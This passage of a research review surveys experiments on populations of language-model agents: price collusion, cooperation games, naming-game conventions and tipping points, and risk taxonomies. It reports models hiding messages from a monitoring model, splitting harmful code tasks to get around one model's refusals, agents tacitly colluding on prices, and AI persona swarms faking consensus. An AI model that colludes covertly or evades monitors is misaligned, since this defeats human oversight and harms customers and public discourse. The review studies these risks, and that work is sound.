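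| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pot | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Contribution threshold | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Welfare is the total that all players earned, on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%).

The shared pot shows why group size matters. Each point contributed becomes two, which the group splits equally. In a group of four, the contributor gets back half a point and loses the other half. In a group of 64, it gets back 0.03 points and loses nearly the whole point. Small groups also sometimes consist entirely of cooperators, which almost never happens with 64 players. Those all-cooperator groups do well, and other users copy them.

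No user in the simulation wanted a bad result, and the models never changed. Copying changed only which instructions were common. Tests on small groups could also have been misleading. Gemini's strategies preserved the shared resource well in groups of four, whatever the mix of attitudes, but a group of 64 using just its collective strategies achieved only about half the possible welfare. The simulation is a better example of a population-level risk than the fishing experiment, where testing one agent was quite informative.

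Real users may not know what others earn, and changing to another assistant takes time and money. Willis and colleagues offer the simulation as a guide to the direction of the pressure and do not predict how fast or how far it would go.

### When memory made cooperation worse

In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) found that agents with more memory cooperated less. They placed 100 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, by now an old model, on a simulated plane, where each played the prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours and could move towards or away from them. On average, about 90% of agents cooperated when they had no memory, 26% when they remembered one encounter per opponent, and 8% when they remembered three.

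The payoffs don't explain the 90% cooperation among agents with no memory. In this game T was 2, R was 1 and P was −1, so the condition requires qδ to be at least a third, which is a low threshold. But agents with no memory could not punish past defection, so their cooperation must have come from something other than fear of punishment. Hishiki and colleagues point to the model's own cooperative disposition. The agents could also see whether each neighbour was currently cooperating.

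Memory gave the agents grounds for distrust. Half of them started as defectors, so the earliest records contained many defections. The software also reversed 3% of choices at random, so even if a neighbour always meant to cooperate, a record of three encounters with it had a 9% chance of including an accidental defection. If agents don't forgive, such accidents will lead to lasting feuds. The derivation avoids this problem by assuming that accidents never happen. The agents' explanations also became more negative about the past as their memories grew longer, even in the first 30 steps.

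The agents' personalities also affected cooperation. Each agent had scores for traits such as agreeableness and neuroticism. Without these scores, cooperation fell less, from 96% with no memory to 51% with three remembered encounters. A few suspicious agents may have been enough to start the collapse.

### Prices set by newer models

Fish and colleagues repeated their pricing experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, using the prompt that had led to the highest prices. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72, so these newer, much more capable agents still priced well above the competitive level of 1.47.

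Keppo and colleagues tested a small DeepSeek model in the same kind of market. Two agents told to value future profits priced 22% above the competitive level, while two told to care only about the current round set competitive prices. When one of the agents told to value future profits could not see its rival's past prices, the markup fell to 7%. The condition predicts this drop because hiding past prices lowers q.

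They also concluded that collusion weakens with more sellers, because the figure fell to 11% with four agents. However, they measured this against the competitive price for two sellers. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, uses the same standard demand formula and settings to calculate a competitive price of 1.33 for four sellers. The four agents' average price of 1.63 was about 23% above that, so adding sellers may have helped customers without making the agents much more competitive.

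In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), prices again depended heavily on what the agents could see. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the round-by-round history with a summary, roughly halved the amount by which prices exceeded the competitive level. Shortening the history did not lower prices, so its content mattered more than its length.

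Hiding prices is not a reliable remedy, though. In one run, Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that could see its rival's prices with one that couldn't. The second agent inferred from its own sales that high prices were still profitable. The market price averaged 0.26 over the last 100 rounds, about twice the competitive level, and the second agent earned 71% of the profit.

Lee used the cheapest model from each of four companies, with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum, and ran four-firm markets for 200 rounds. On a scale where 0% means competitive profits and 100% means monopoly profits, markets in which every firm used Claude averaged 79%, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. In GPT markets, prices drifted to an average of 2.62, above the monopoly price of 2.05. These prices hurt customers and drove so many of them away that the firms' profits fell below the competitive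 level.

The threat of punishment explains these results only in part. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds and mostly stabilized. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini agents lowered their price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude agents 18%. In mixed markets, the models that priced a little below Gemini earned more than it did. Four of the 20 all-Gemini markets stayed at 3.00, which was bad for the firms as well. Those four markets look more like the arbitrary conventions that agents settle on in naming-game experiments than like a clever cartel.

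Mixing models did not reliably lower prices either. Markets split between Gemini and Claude reached 92%, while markets with one firm on each of the four models reached 2%. Overall, mixed markets averaged 31% and single-model markets averaged 40%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Do the games predict what deployed agents will do?

Many of these prompts reveal which game the model is playing. Hishiki and colleagues gave their agents the full table of payoffs. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a design that calls the two choices blue and yellow, but the prompt still lists the points, so a model trained on text about the game could recognise it. The pricing experiments are less open to this objection, because Fish and colleagues withheld the demand formula from their agents and said nothing about how to treat rivals,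 as did Lee.

Even so, the models were trained on text about collusion. In Lee's markets, words such as "collude" appeared in 21% to 34% of the notes written by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek agents, although the prompt never used them. This makes it hard to claim that the agents discovered collusion for themselves. It matters less for predicting what deployed agents will do, because they run on models trained on the same text. Fish and colleagues suggest that publishing more antitrust cases could make collusive pricing more common, though nobody has tested this.

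The low stakes are a more serious limitation. Fish and colleagues varied the currency unit by a factor of ten, but this changed only the size of the numbers. No firm could go bankrupt, and no owner or regulator could step in. Real agents can also often communicate. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs in which agents colluded through channels other than price, so price-only experiments could understate the problem.

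The condition seems to predict how models behave in extreme cases but to be little help in between. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which models' cooperation hardly changed with the chance of another round, although this chance strongly affects people. Fish and colleagues found almost no change in price when they told agents that earlier profit was better than later profit. Keppo and colleagues did find a large effect, but they compared two extremes, agents that valued the future highly and agents told to ignore it.

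Models also differ too much for results from one to be generalised to the rest. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, while the four models Lee tested earned anything from near-monopoly profits to none. Most of the models in the newer experiments were small or cheap versions, and a company's more capable model may behave differently. For example, prices stayed profitable for both firms fairly consistently with GPT-5.2 but drifted with GPT-5 nano.

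The best evidence from a real market concerns simpler software. A study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, cited by Lee, found that profit margins rose where two local rivals had both adopted pricing software, but not where only one had. A trial at a single station would not have revealed the effect. Airlines including Delta have begun to use generative AI in pricing, but Keppo and colleagues noted in January 2026 that such systems were too new for there to be public data on their effects.

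## 2025 and 2026: how agent populations settle on shared conventions

A convention is a behaviour that each member of a group follows because the others do. British drivers keep left because other drivers keep left, and keeping right would work just as well if everybody did it. Nobody gains by breaking a convention alone, whereas a player in the prisoner's dilemma gains by defecting. Agents need conventions too, such as whether 03/04 means 3 April or 4 March, and the OpenAI agents of July 2026 invented some of their own. Experiments since 2024 have tested how a population of agents arrives at a convention and how many planted agents it takes to change one.

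### The naming game

In each round of the naming game, software picks two agents at random, and each chooses a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain points if the names match and lose points if they differ. Each agent remembers only its last few meetings, and none sees what the whole population is doing.

Suppose ten agents choose between the names Q and M and have no preference. One name will probably lead from the start, because an even split happens only about a quarter of the time. Say six agents choose Q. Suppose also that each agent remembers the names its last three partners chose and plays the more common one. If a share p of the agents play Q, the chance that at least two of three partners played it is

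3p² − 2p³

With p = 0.6, this comes to 0.648, so after three more meetings each, about 65% of the agents should be playing Q. Putting 0.648 back into the formula gives 72%, and repeating this gives 80%, 90%, 97% and 99.8%. These are averages, so in a group of ten M could still win by luck. But a lead that arose by chance will usually grow until everyone uses the same name.

The lead grows because the agents remember several meetings. If each agent copied only its last partner, it would play Q with probability 0.6, and the lead would not change on average.

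*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) reports experiments in which populations of 24 language-model agents played the game. The agents chose from ten letters, which the software listed in a new random order each time. Each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Its prompt contained a record of its last five meetings and an instruction to maximise its own points, but did not mention a wider population.

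The experiments used Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all weak models by current standards. Populations of every model agreed on one letter, and all except those of Llama 2, the least advanced model, did so within 15 rounds. In further tests, 200 Llama 3 agents agreed about as quickly as 24. The agents had no tools and could not recognise one another, so memory was the only one of the four capabilities that mattered here.

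### A bias that no single agent showed

If all the names are equally good, populations should settle on each equally often. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested this by cutting the list to two names, Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with a fair coin. Yet all 40 Llama 3.1 populations settled on M. The researchers call this a collective bias.

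It came from the way the model reacted to its memories. An agent that had failed to match twice, first playing M when its partner played Q and then Q when its partner played M, chose M next 85% of the time. An agent with the same history but with M and Q swapped chose Q only 45% of the time. Across the most likely histories, the chance of playing M at the third meeting was 56%, and a small lead like that grows as the lead did in the worked example.

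Llama 3 populations chose M in all 40 runs, and Llama 2 populations did so in 36. The bias was less clear in Claude populations, which chose M in 26 runs. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

A tester could in principle find such a bias in a single model by trying every possible memory. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) did almost this in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. With two names and five remembered meetings, there are 1,365 possible memories. The researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each name after each memory, then used these probabilities to simulate large populations with little compute. They still needed the simulation because the outcome also depends on how often each memory occurs, which depends on what the other agents do.

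The experiments used four models and eleven pairs of socially loaded words. With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", populations of three agents settled on "African" in 60% of runs. The figure rose to 72% with ten agents, 98% with 100 and 100% with 1,000. Interaction could also reverse a preference. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay". A trial with a few agents could therefore make the outcome look uncertain even when a large population would choose the same word every time.

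The words in this game were only labels, so the results don't show that the agents would treat any group of people differently. But the same process could matter where a choice has consequences. A single purchasing agent that slightly prefers one of two equally good suppliers does little harm, but if a population of agents turned that preference into a convention, every order would go to the same firm.

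### How few agents can overturn a convention

Once a population has settled on a convention, someone can try to change it by planting agents that always use the other name. Researchers call these agents a committed minority and the number needed to convert everyone else the critical mass.

The worked example shows why there is a sharp threshold. Suppose everyone plays Q, and an attacker then replaces a share c of the agents with ones that always play M. If M makes up a share p of all the names played, the ordinary agents play it with probability 3p² − 2p³, so the population can settle only where

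p = c + (1 − c)(3p² − 2p³)

The tipping point is exactly c = 1/9, or one planted agent in every nine agents. With c at 10%, M settles at about 17% of play, mostly from the planted agents. With c at 12%, the equation has no solution below p = 1, so M spreads until everyone uses it.

Flint Ashery and colleagues measured the critical mass by filling every agent's memory with one name and then adding agents committed to the other.

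| Model | Population | Planted agents needed to overturn M, the favoured name | Planted agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 populations drifted from Q to M without any planted agents. Llama 2 populations moved away from M only when planted agents were a majority. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25% planted participants. The Llama 3 figures are hard to compare with the rest because those agents remembered three meetings instead of five and the researchers ran only three trials.

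In all these games, as in the infection model, any agent could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the probabilities that Flint and colleagues had recorded to simulate agents on networks, where each agent met only its own partners. In their most uneven network, a few hubs had many partners, as a large company's scheduling agent might, while many agents had only four or five. To overturn a convention among 10,000 agents, an attacker needed to control a median of 3% of them if it took over the hubs, 16% if it chose agents at random, and 35% if it took over only the least connected agents.

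For most of the models, conventions were easier to overturn in populations on networks than in populations where everyone could meet. In two of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the network also changed which word won. Populations of 10,000 GPT-4o agents always chose "she" over "he" when any two agents could meet, but "he" won 95% of the time when each agent had four fixed partners. A safety test that pairs agents at random may therefore wrongly predict both which convention wins and how easily it can be overturned.

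### Following the majority

An agent in the naming game learns what others do only by meeting them. In *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (*Science Advances*, 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia instead let each agent see everyone else's current choice. Half the agents started with one meaningless option and half with the other. The software picked one agent at a time, listed those choices and asked which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, and nothing in the prompt rewarded agreement or asked for it.

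Most of the ten models tended to follow the majority, and one formula described how strongly. Let m be the share of agents supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second. The probability that an agent chooses the first option is

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, the majority force, differs between models. Suppose 60% of the agents support the first option, so m = 0.2. If β is 0, an agent ignores the others and chooses at random. If β is 1, it chooses the first option about 60% of the time, which merely preserves the split. If β is 3, it does so 77% of the time, and the majority grows.

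Physicists use the same formula for magnets. Each atom in a piece of iron acts like a tiny magnet that tends to line up with the others, while heat knocks atoms out of line. The Curie–Weiss model simplifies this by having every atom respond to the average direction of all the rest, and β is the inverse of temperature. When the iron cools enough for β to exceed 1, most of the atoms line up and the iron becomes magnetic. Researchers can borrow the physicists' calculations, but the comparison doesn't explain why a language model follows a majority.

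Complete agreement requires a force β stronger than 1. With β = 2, about 98% of a large group ends up on one side, but a few agents keep switching sides. In a small group, all the agents will soon agree by chance. In a large group, this hardly ever happens unless β is above roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also fell as the group grew. The critical group size is the point at which β becomes too weak for the group to agree. The time to reach agreement grows slowly with size below that point but exponentially above it, so in practice groups larger than the critical size never fully agree.

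The critical size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested.

To see what happens beyond the critical size, the researchers started with 150 Llama 3 agents and split any group by opinion if it failed to agree in the time allowed. After ten iterations, all the groups were small enough to be stable. The simulation imposed these splits, and the agents had no way to leave a group themselves. A group too large to agree completely can still have a large majority, and a mistake made by 98% of a population could do nearly as much harm as one made by all of it.

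More capable models generally had larger critical sizes, but GPT-4o, though newer than GPT-4 Turbo, had less than a tenth of its critical size. Skill at counting doesn't explain the differences either. The preprint *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) reports a test in which models only had to name which of two letters was more frequent in a list of 501. When the letters were almost equally common, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75%. Yet GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow the majority even in groups of 20 when the prompt described the letters as friends' opinions. Two of five differently worded prompts also changed Llama 3's behaviour substantially.

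The title's "human scale" refers to an estimate that people can maintain informal groups of about 150 to 300. But human groups do much more than agree on one of two letters. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the experiment showed only "a basic ingredient" of working together.

### Groups that get stuck on an opinion their members disfavour

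Models often favour one option when the options mean something. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with nine models, including GPT-5 mini, and 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political or social. It added a bias h to the formula, which became ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}. A positive h favours the first opinion.

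A group can get stuck on the opinion its members disfavour if the majority force outweighs their bias. By the paper's formula, this is possible at β = 3 for any bias h below 0.43. An agent with a bias just under that limit would choose its preferred opinion 93% of the time if the others were evenly divided, so even a strong preference in each agent doesn't guarantee that the group will settle on that opinion.

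Groups of 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B always came to support "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when they started evenly split. When 90% of the agents started out favoring biological sex classification, virtually every run ended with that view. Between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the groups always settled on renewable energy, whatever the starting split. Based on measured values of β and h, Gemma groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, and GPT-5 mini groups on about 30%. The paper calls stuck groups misaligned, meaning only that they hold the opposite opinion to the one they would have reached from an even start.

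Planted agents could push a group into this state and then leave. After the researchers added 35 stubborn agents to the 50 Gemma agents and later removed them, the group kept its new opinion on gender. Those 35 made up 41% of the enlarged group, although in some other cases fewer than 10% were enough. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents changed the group's opinion only while they were present.

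These agents had no memory. The group preserved the opinion because each agent read the others' current choices and conformed to them. Restarting the agents one at a time would not have removed the opinion, because each new agent would have read the same list of choices.

An attacker may not need many agents, because each agent responds to the opinions it sees, regardless of who posted them. A few accounts that post constantly can look like a majority, and so can a swarm built to fake public agreement.

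### Did the models already know the answer?

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argued that convergence in the naming game is trivial because the rules make agents favour a name that has just produced a match. They also argued that the models had read about such games in training and may simply have reproduced the known result. They showed the rules to 14 models, and most recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Many also predicted that the players would converge.

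In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues pointed out that the models had described a game between two players. When asked directly, every model they tested answered that it faced a single opponent. An agent that followed the recommended strategy rigidly would keep the first name that matched, and different pairs would get stuck on different names. They also argued that an agent cannot work out from knowledge of the game which of two equivalent names will win, and that such knowledge does not explain why a population abandons a settled name when a minority keeps using another.

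The reply is more persuasive on bias and tipping points than on convergence, because a model could plausibly have learned from its training data that players in such games converge. Nobody has yet run the test that Barrie and Törnberg would find most convincing, which would use a game too new to appear in any model's training data.

### From games to working agents

Agents can settle on a shared convention without a reward for matching. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia offered none, and *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) describes a naming game without explicit rewards in which 24 GPT-4o agents moved from an even mix of names towards one of them. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) found that models depart from the game's classic rules. An agent sometimes rejects a name it already knows, or drops all its names for one it has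 never seen. The paper also warns that any choice of prompt wording can add bias.

A bigger gap is that no agent in these experiments lost anything by joining the wrong majority. The agents also couldn't check their opinions against the world. A coding agent can run a program and see that it fails, which should make it harder for a group to settle on a bad method. This protection is weaker where feedback comes late or not at all, as when choosing between suppliers or judging a job applicant. The renewable-energy result also suggests that a strong enough preference can withstand social pressure, at least in some models.

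Real populations are also more varied than those in the main experiments, each of which used copies of one model with almost identical instructions. Mixing models might stop a shared bias from growing, but Flint and colleagues left this for future work. But many firms do run numerous copies of one model, and *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) includes failures caused by such uniformity in its list of risks from interacting agents.

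Suppose a firm has five agents check a document and accepts the majority's verdict. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. If they are copies that all make the same errors, it is right only 80% of the time. Even independent checkers can err together if they see one another's verdicts before answering, because the later ones may follow the earlier ones, and the firm would see five agents in agreement, just as it would with copies.

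Some groups will include both agents and people. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports an experiment with such groups, in which the share of agents affected both how strongly a group agreed and what it agreed on. The effects did not simply grow as agents replaced people, so the result at one proportion did not reliably predict the result at another.

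## 2025 to early 2026: what researchers predicted

By early 2025, researchers had watched agents pass on malicious instructions, keep prices high and settle on conventions, but nearly always in a laboratory. Companies were preparing to run far more agents on shared networks, and several groups of researchers tried to predict what might go wrong. Their boldest prediction was that a group of agents could gain abilities or goals that none of its members had.

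### Three ways for a population to fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the taxonomy that many later papers start from. It leaves out risks that would look much the same with a single agent, and sorts the rest by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same goal.

Miscoordination means that agents with the same goal fail to act together. Researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. Each trained model followed its own rules, so testing either one alone could have missed the problem.

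Conflict, in their broad sense, occurs when agents with different goals reach one outcome although another available outcome would have been better for some of them and worse for none. Their examples include a 2024 war game by Rivera and colleagues in which agents controlled eight countries. All five models tested escalated, even from a neutral start and with peaceful options available. It is hard to say how much of the escalation came from interaction between the agents, since a model that tends to use force might escalate against any opponent.

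Collusion is cooperation that people don't want. In the 2024 experiment by Motwani and colleagues, one model hid a message in ordinary-looking text for another to decode, while an equally capable model checked the text. GPT-4 got messages past the checker 26% of the time, GPT-3.5 did so 18% of the time, and GPT-2 couldn't do it. The rates rose when the two models shared background knowledge that the checker lacked. The researchers had told the models to hide messages, so the experiment didn't test whether models would do so without being told. But many safety schemes use one AI system to watch another, and those schemes would fail if the two systems cooperated.

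Hammond and colleagues expected miscoordination to become less of a problem as models got better at communicating. But they thought conflict and collusion could get worse, because more capable models are better at pursuing goals that clash with what people want.

They also described seven risk factors, which can overlap and can each contribute to more than one kind of failure.

| Risk factor | How it can cause harm | Example |
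|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something that another needs to know | Buyers distrust an honest seller because they can't check its claims |
| Network effects | Errors or changes spread through connections | After eight AI rewrites of 100 news articles, a model's correct answers about them fell from about 96% to under 60% |
| Selection pressures | Training or customers' choices favour harmful traits | Developers keep the agents that beat their rivals, and those turn out to be the aggressive ones |
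| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to one another in a loop | US shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes in the "flash crash" of 2010 |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or make threats they can't take back | The Soviet "Dead Hand" system was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the leadership was incapacitated |
| Emergent agency | A group gains an ability or goal that its members lack | Narrow chemistry systems together design a dangerous compound |
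| Multi-agent security | Attackers use many agents, or exploit the links between them | Malicious text copies itself from agent to agent |

The taxonomy soon influenced how researchers classified safety tests. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) has a separate category for multi-agent risks and cites the seven factors.

### When a group can do what no member can

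Emergent agency is the most speculative of the seven. Hammond and colleagues argued that AI systems with narrow abilities might combine to do things none of them could do alone, as termites do when they build a mound.

In one chemistry example, one system plans research, another predicts the properties of molecules and a third synthesises chemicals. None could develop a new poison alone. If someone connects them in a loop, the planner can propose molecules, the predictor can rank them, and the synthesiser can make the most promising ones and return the results to the planner. Enough repetitions could produce a dangerous compound far beyond what any of the three could design alone. Tool use matters most here because each system acts as a tool for the others.

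Short-sighted systems can also combine into one that plans ahead. Suppose an agent always picks the action with the highest score. Action A earns 5 points now and nothing later, while action B earns 1 point now and 10 later. If the scores count only immediate points, the agent picks A. Now add a second system that only estimates the total points each action will eventually earn. It scores A at 5 and B at 11, so the agent picks B. The agent still only compares scores and the second system only estimates them, but together they pursue a distant reward. Researchers have long used this arrangement, called the actor-critic algorithm, to train AI systems.

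A group of agents could acquire goals as well as abilities. Hammond and colleagues attribute a goal to a group only when this helps to predict what the group will do. They imagine moderation bots on a social network, each programmed only to increase engagement or to filter out content that users dislike. Together, the bots might steer users' political views in a consistent direction. One way to tell whether this was a goal or a side effect would be to block the route by which the bots influence users. If the bots then found another route to the same political result, it would make more sense to attribute a goal to the group.

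In the closest experiment, Jones and colleagues (2024) paired Claude 3 Opus, a capable model that refused harmful requests, with a weaker Llama 2 model whose safeguards they had disabled. Each model alone produced vulnerable code less than 3% of the time. The pair did so 43% of the time, because the researchers gave the difficult but innocent-looking parts to Claude and the openly harmful parts to Llama. Hammond and colleagues distinguish this kind of accumulation of abilities from true emergence. The chemistry example could also be called accumulation if a person connects the systems, but it would be more clearly emergent if the systems found and used one another unprompted.

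The researchers acknowledged that they knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents. The best demonstration they could cite used simple robots, modelled on termites, that built large structures without a central controller.

### General ability spread across a network

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and three colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that are not general individually. They define AGI as a system that can do any task humans can routinely do. Most safety research assumes instead that a company will build AGI as a single model, which it can test before release.

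They give the example of a financial report. One agent divides up the job, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth writes code to analyse them. The example is weaker than the general argument, since a single agent with all of those tools could do the whole job. The general argument has four premises:

- Each model has uneven skills. It may solve very hard scientific problems and still make mistakes on easy ones.
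- Agents specialise. Developers give them different tools and build different software around them, so one agent can often do what another can't.
- Specialists cost less. The most capable models are too expensive for most tasks, so customers will create a market for cheaper agents.
- Agents can find and use one another easily. Shared technical standards already let agents made by different companies exchange requests. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), which the argument builds on, described a new economic layer of such agents as inevitable.

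If all this is true, a network of agents could cover the full range of human tasks before any single model does. This might go unnoticed, because each developer would be testing only its own agent. The change could also be sudden, for example if someone introduced much better software for dividing work among agents.

The premise about cost is the weakest. It explains why a firm would use a cheap agent to sort its invoices, but not why a network would become general before a single model did. For that, the specialists must have skills that the best model lacks, not just lower costs. The premise about uneven skills has also weakened. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models had a time horizon of under three hours on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In November 2026, METR reported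 horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

Tomašev and colleagues proposed that a network would have to routinely solve tasks that no member could solve alone to count as a patchwork AGI, and do so across a broad enough range of subjects to be considered general. They thought that people might supply some of the missing skills, such as physical work. The network would then still count in a weaker sense, provided the agents set the objectives.

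### How one operator could fake a crowd

People can also use a population of agents to do harm deliberately. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warned that one person could run thousands of AI personas that look like independent members of the public. *Science* published the paper in January 2026.

Some researchers define a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared aims while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms.

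Suppose 12 of the 40 people discussing a road closure in a local forum support it. If an operator adds 30 personas that also support it, apparent support rises from 30% to 60% (42 of 70 participants), although nobody has changed their mind. Schroeder and colleagues expect some of the other 28 people to then come to support the closure, because people often judge an opinion by how many of their peers hold it.

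A persona that has posted about local football for two years looks more like a neighbour, and would look less suspicious than thirty new accounts with the same message. Its memory helps it stay consistent when someone asks about an earlier post. Shared memory would let every persona in a swarm reuse an argument that had worked for one of them. Varied wording and posting times would also help the swarm evade detectors that look for accounts behaving alike.

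The evidence that this would change votes is much weaker. Schroeder and colleagues cite Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, in which people ran the fake accounts. One percent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. AI removes some limits on such a campaign, particularly the cost of staff and the time needed to try new messages, but it may not help much if the main difficulty is getting the attention of people who don't already agree. Language models have changed people's beliefs in laboratory studies, but those participants had agreed to pay attention. Schroeder and colleagues present the political harms as dependent on how platforms are designed and what they reward.

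This is directed misuse, since the operator wants the harm and the agents may be doing what the operator asked. In the driving experiment, nobody wanted the ambulance to get stuck. Both are population-level risks because it takes more than one agent to fake a majority or fail to coordinate. But investigating a fake crowd means finding out who controls the accounts, while investigating the traffic jam means finding out which rules the cars were following. A swarm could also begin as directed misuse and then act in ways its operator didn't intend. Schroeder and colleagues warn that its agents might develop their own norms and abandon the limits their operator had set.

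### From lists of risks to their causes

An engineer can't tell from a list of possible failures which feature of a population to change. Two proposals in early 2026 tried to address this problem.

In January, Ferrarotti and colleagues called for an "interactionist" approach, based on a long debate in psychology about whether people's behaviour comes from their character or their situation. For an agent, character means what the model learned in training, and the situation includes its instructions and what other agents say to it. If an agent starts to deceive others in a group, a researcher should find out whether its training or its situation is responsible. Behaviour caused by the situation may disappear when the agent moves to a new task, unless its stored notes carry it over.

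They also pointed out that ordinary experiments can mislead when agents influence one another. Suppose a researcher warns half the agents in a group about a false rumour and compares the two halves. If the warned agents tell the others, both halves will reject the rumour and the warning will seem useless. With AI agents, researchers can avoid some of these problems by replaying the same conversation with one message changed, which they can't do with people.

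*Agentic Microphysics*, published in April, argues that researchers should try to produce a collective failure from simple rules about how agents interact. They would choose a risk, guess which rules cause it, test the guess in a simulation, try changes that might prevent it, and compare the results with real populations. The last step is essential because producing a failure in one way doesn't prove that it happens that way in practice.

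The paper describes an experiment on herding, which means choosing something because others have chosen it. Agents read a simulated news feed while the researchers vary each story's position and number of likes. If agents herd only when they can see the likes, a designer could reduce herding by hiding the likes, without retraining any model.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study for Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems, added an example in which the harm would be physical. It describes an electricity grid run partly by AI agents. According to Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning*, the agents work at four levels, from single households to cross-border trade.

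One risk is herding. Suppose 100,000 households each have an agent that charges the car when electricity is cheap. If the agents all start charging at the same low price and each charger draws 7 kilowatts, demand jumps by 700 megawatts, about as much as a large generator produces. The price rises, the agents all stop charging, and the price falls again. These swings make the grid harder to run, even though each agent is only trying to save its owner money.

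The study also considers tacit collusion on energy prices, chaotic markets in which different kinds of agents interact, and agents that develop their own ways of communicating. Using a variety of agents might therefore prevent herding but still leave the market unstable. The scenarios are built from existing research, so they show how a failure could happen but not how likely it is.

### The case that the risks were overstated

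The same papers also support much of the sceptics' case. Hammond and colleagues wrote that groups of advanced agents were still rare outside tightly controlled settings. Their real-world examples mostly involved older and simpler software, such as the programs that raised German petrol margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. In 2011, two pricing bots on Amazon reacted to each other until both were offering a biology textbook for $24 million. The flash crash is a less clear example, because later studies concluded that high-frequency trading programs contributed to it but did not cause it.

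There was also good reason to doubt that agents could coordinate well enough to be dangerous. Ferrarotti and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues in which single agents outperformed teams on various tasks. They also cite La Malfa and colleagues, who argued that language models have no native social behaviour and that systems built from them lack basic properties of real multi-agent systems. Small error rates also compound quickly in a team. A plan with ten hand-overs that each work 90% of the time succeeds only about 35% of the time.

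Finally, most of the mechanisms were not new. Economists have studied collusion for decades, computer worms are older than the web, and Mogul wrote about emergent failures in computer systems in 2006. Hammond and colleagues agreed that their risk factors were not specific to AI. On this view, engineers and regulators needed to apply what they already knew, and a new field of research would mostly give existing ideas new names.

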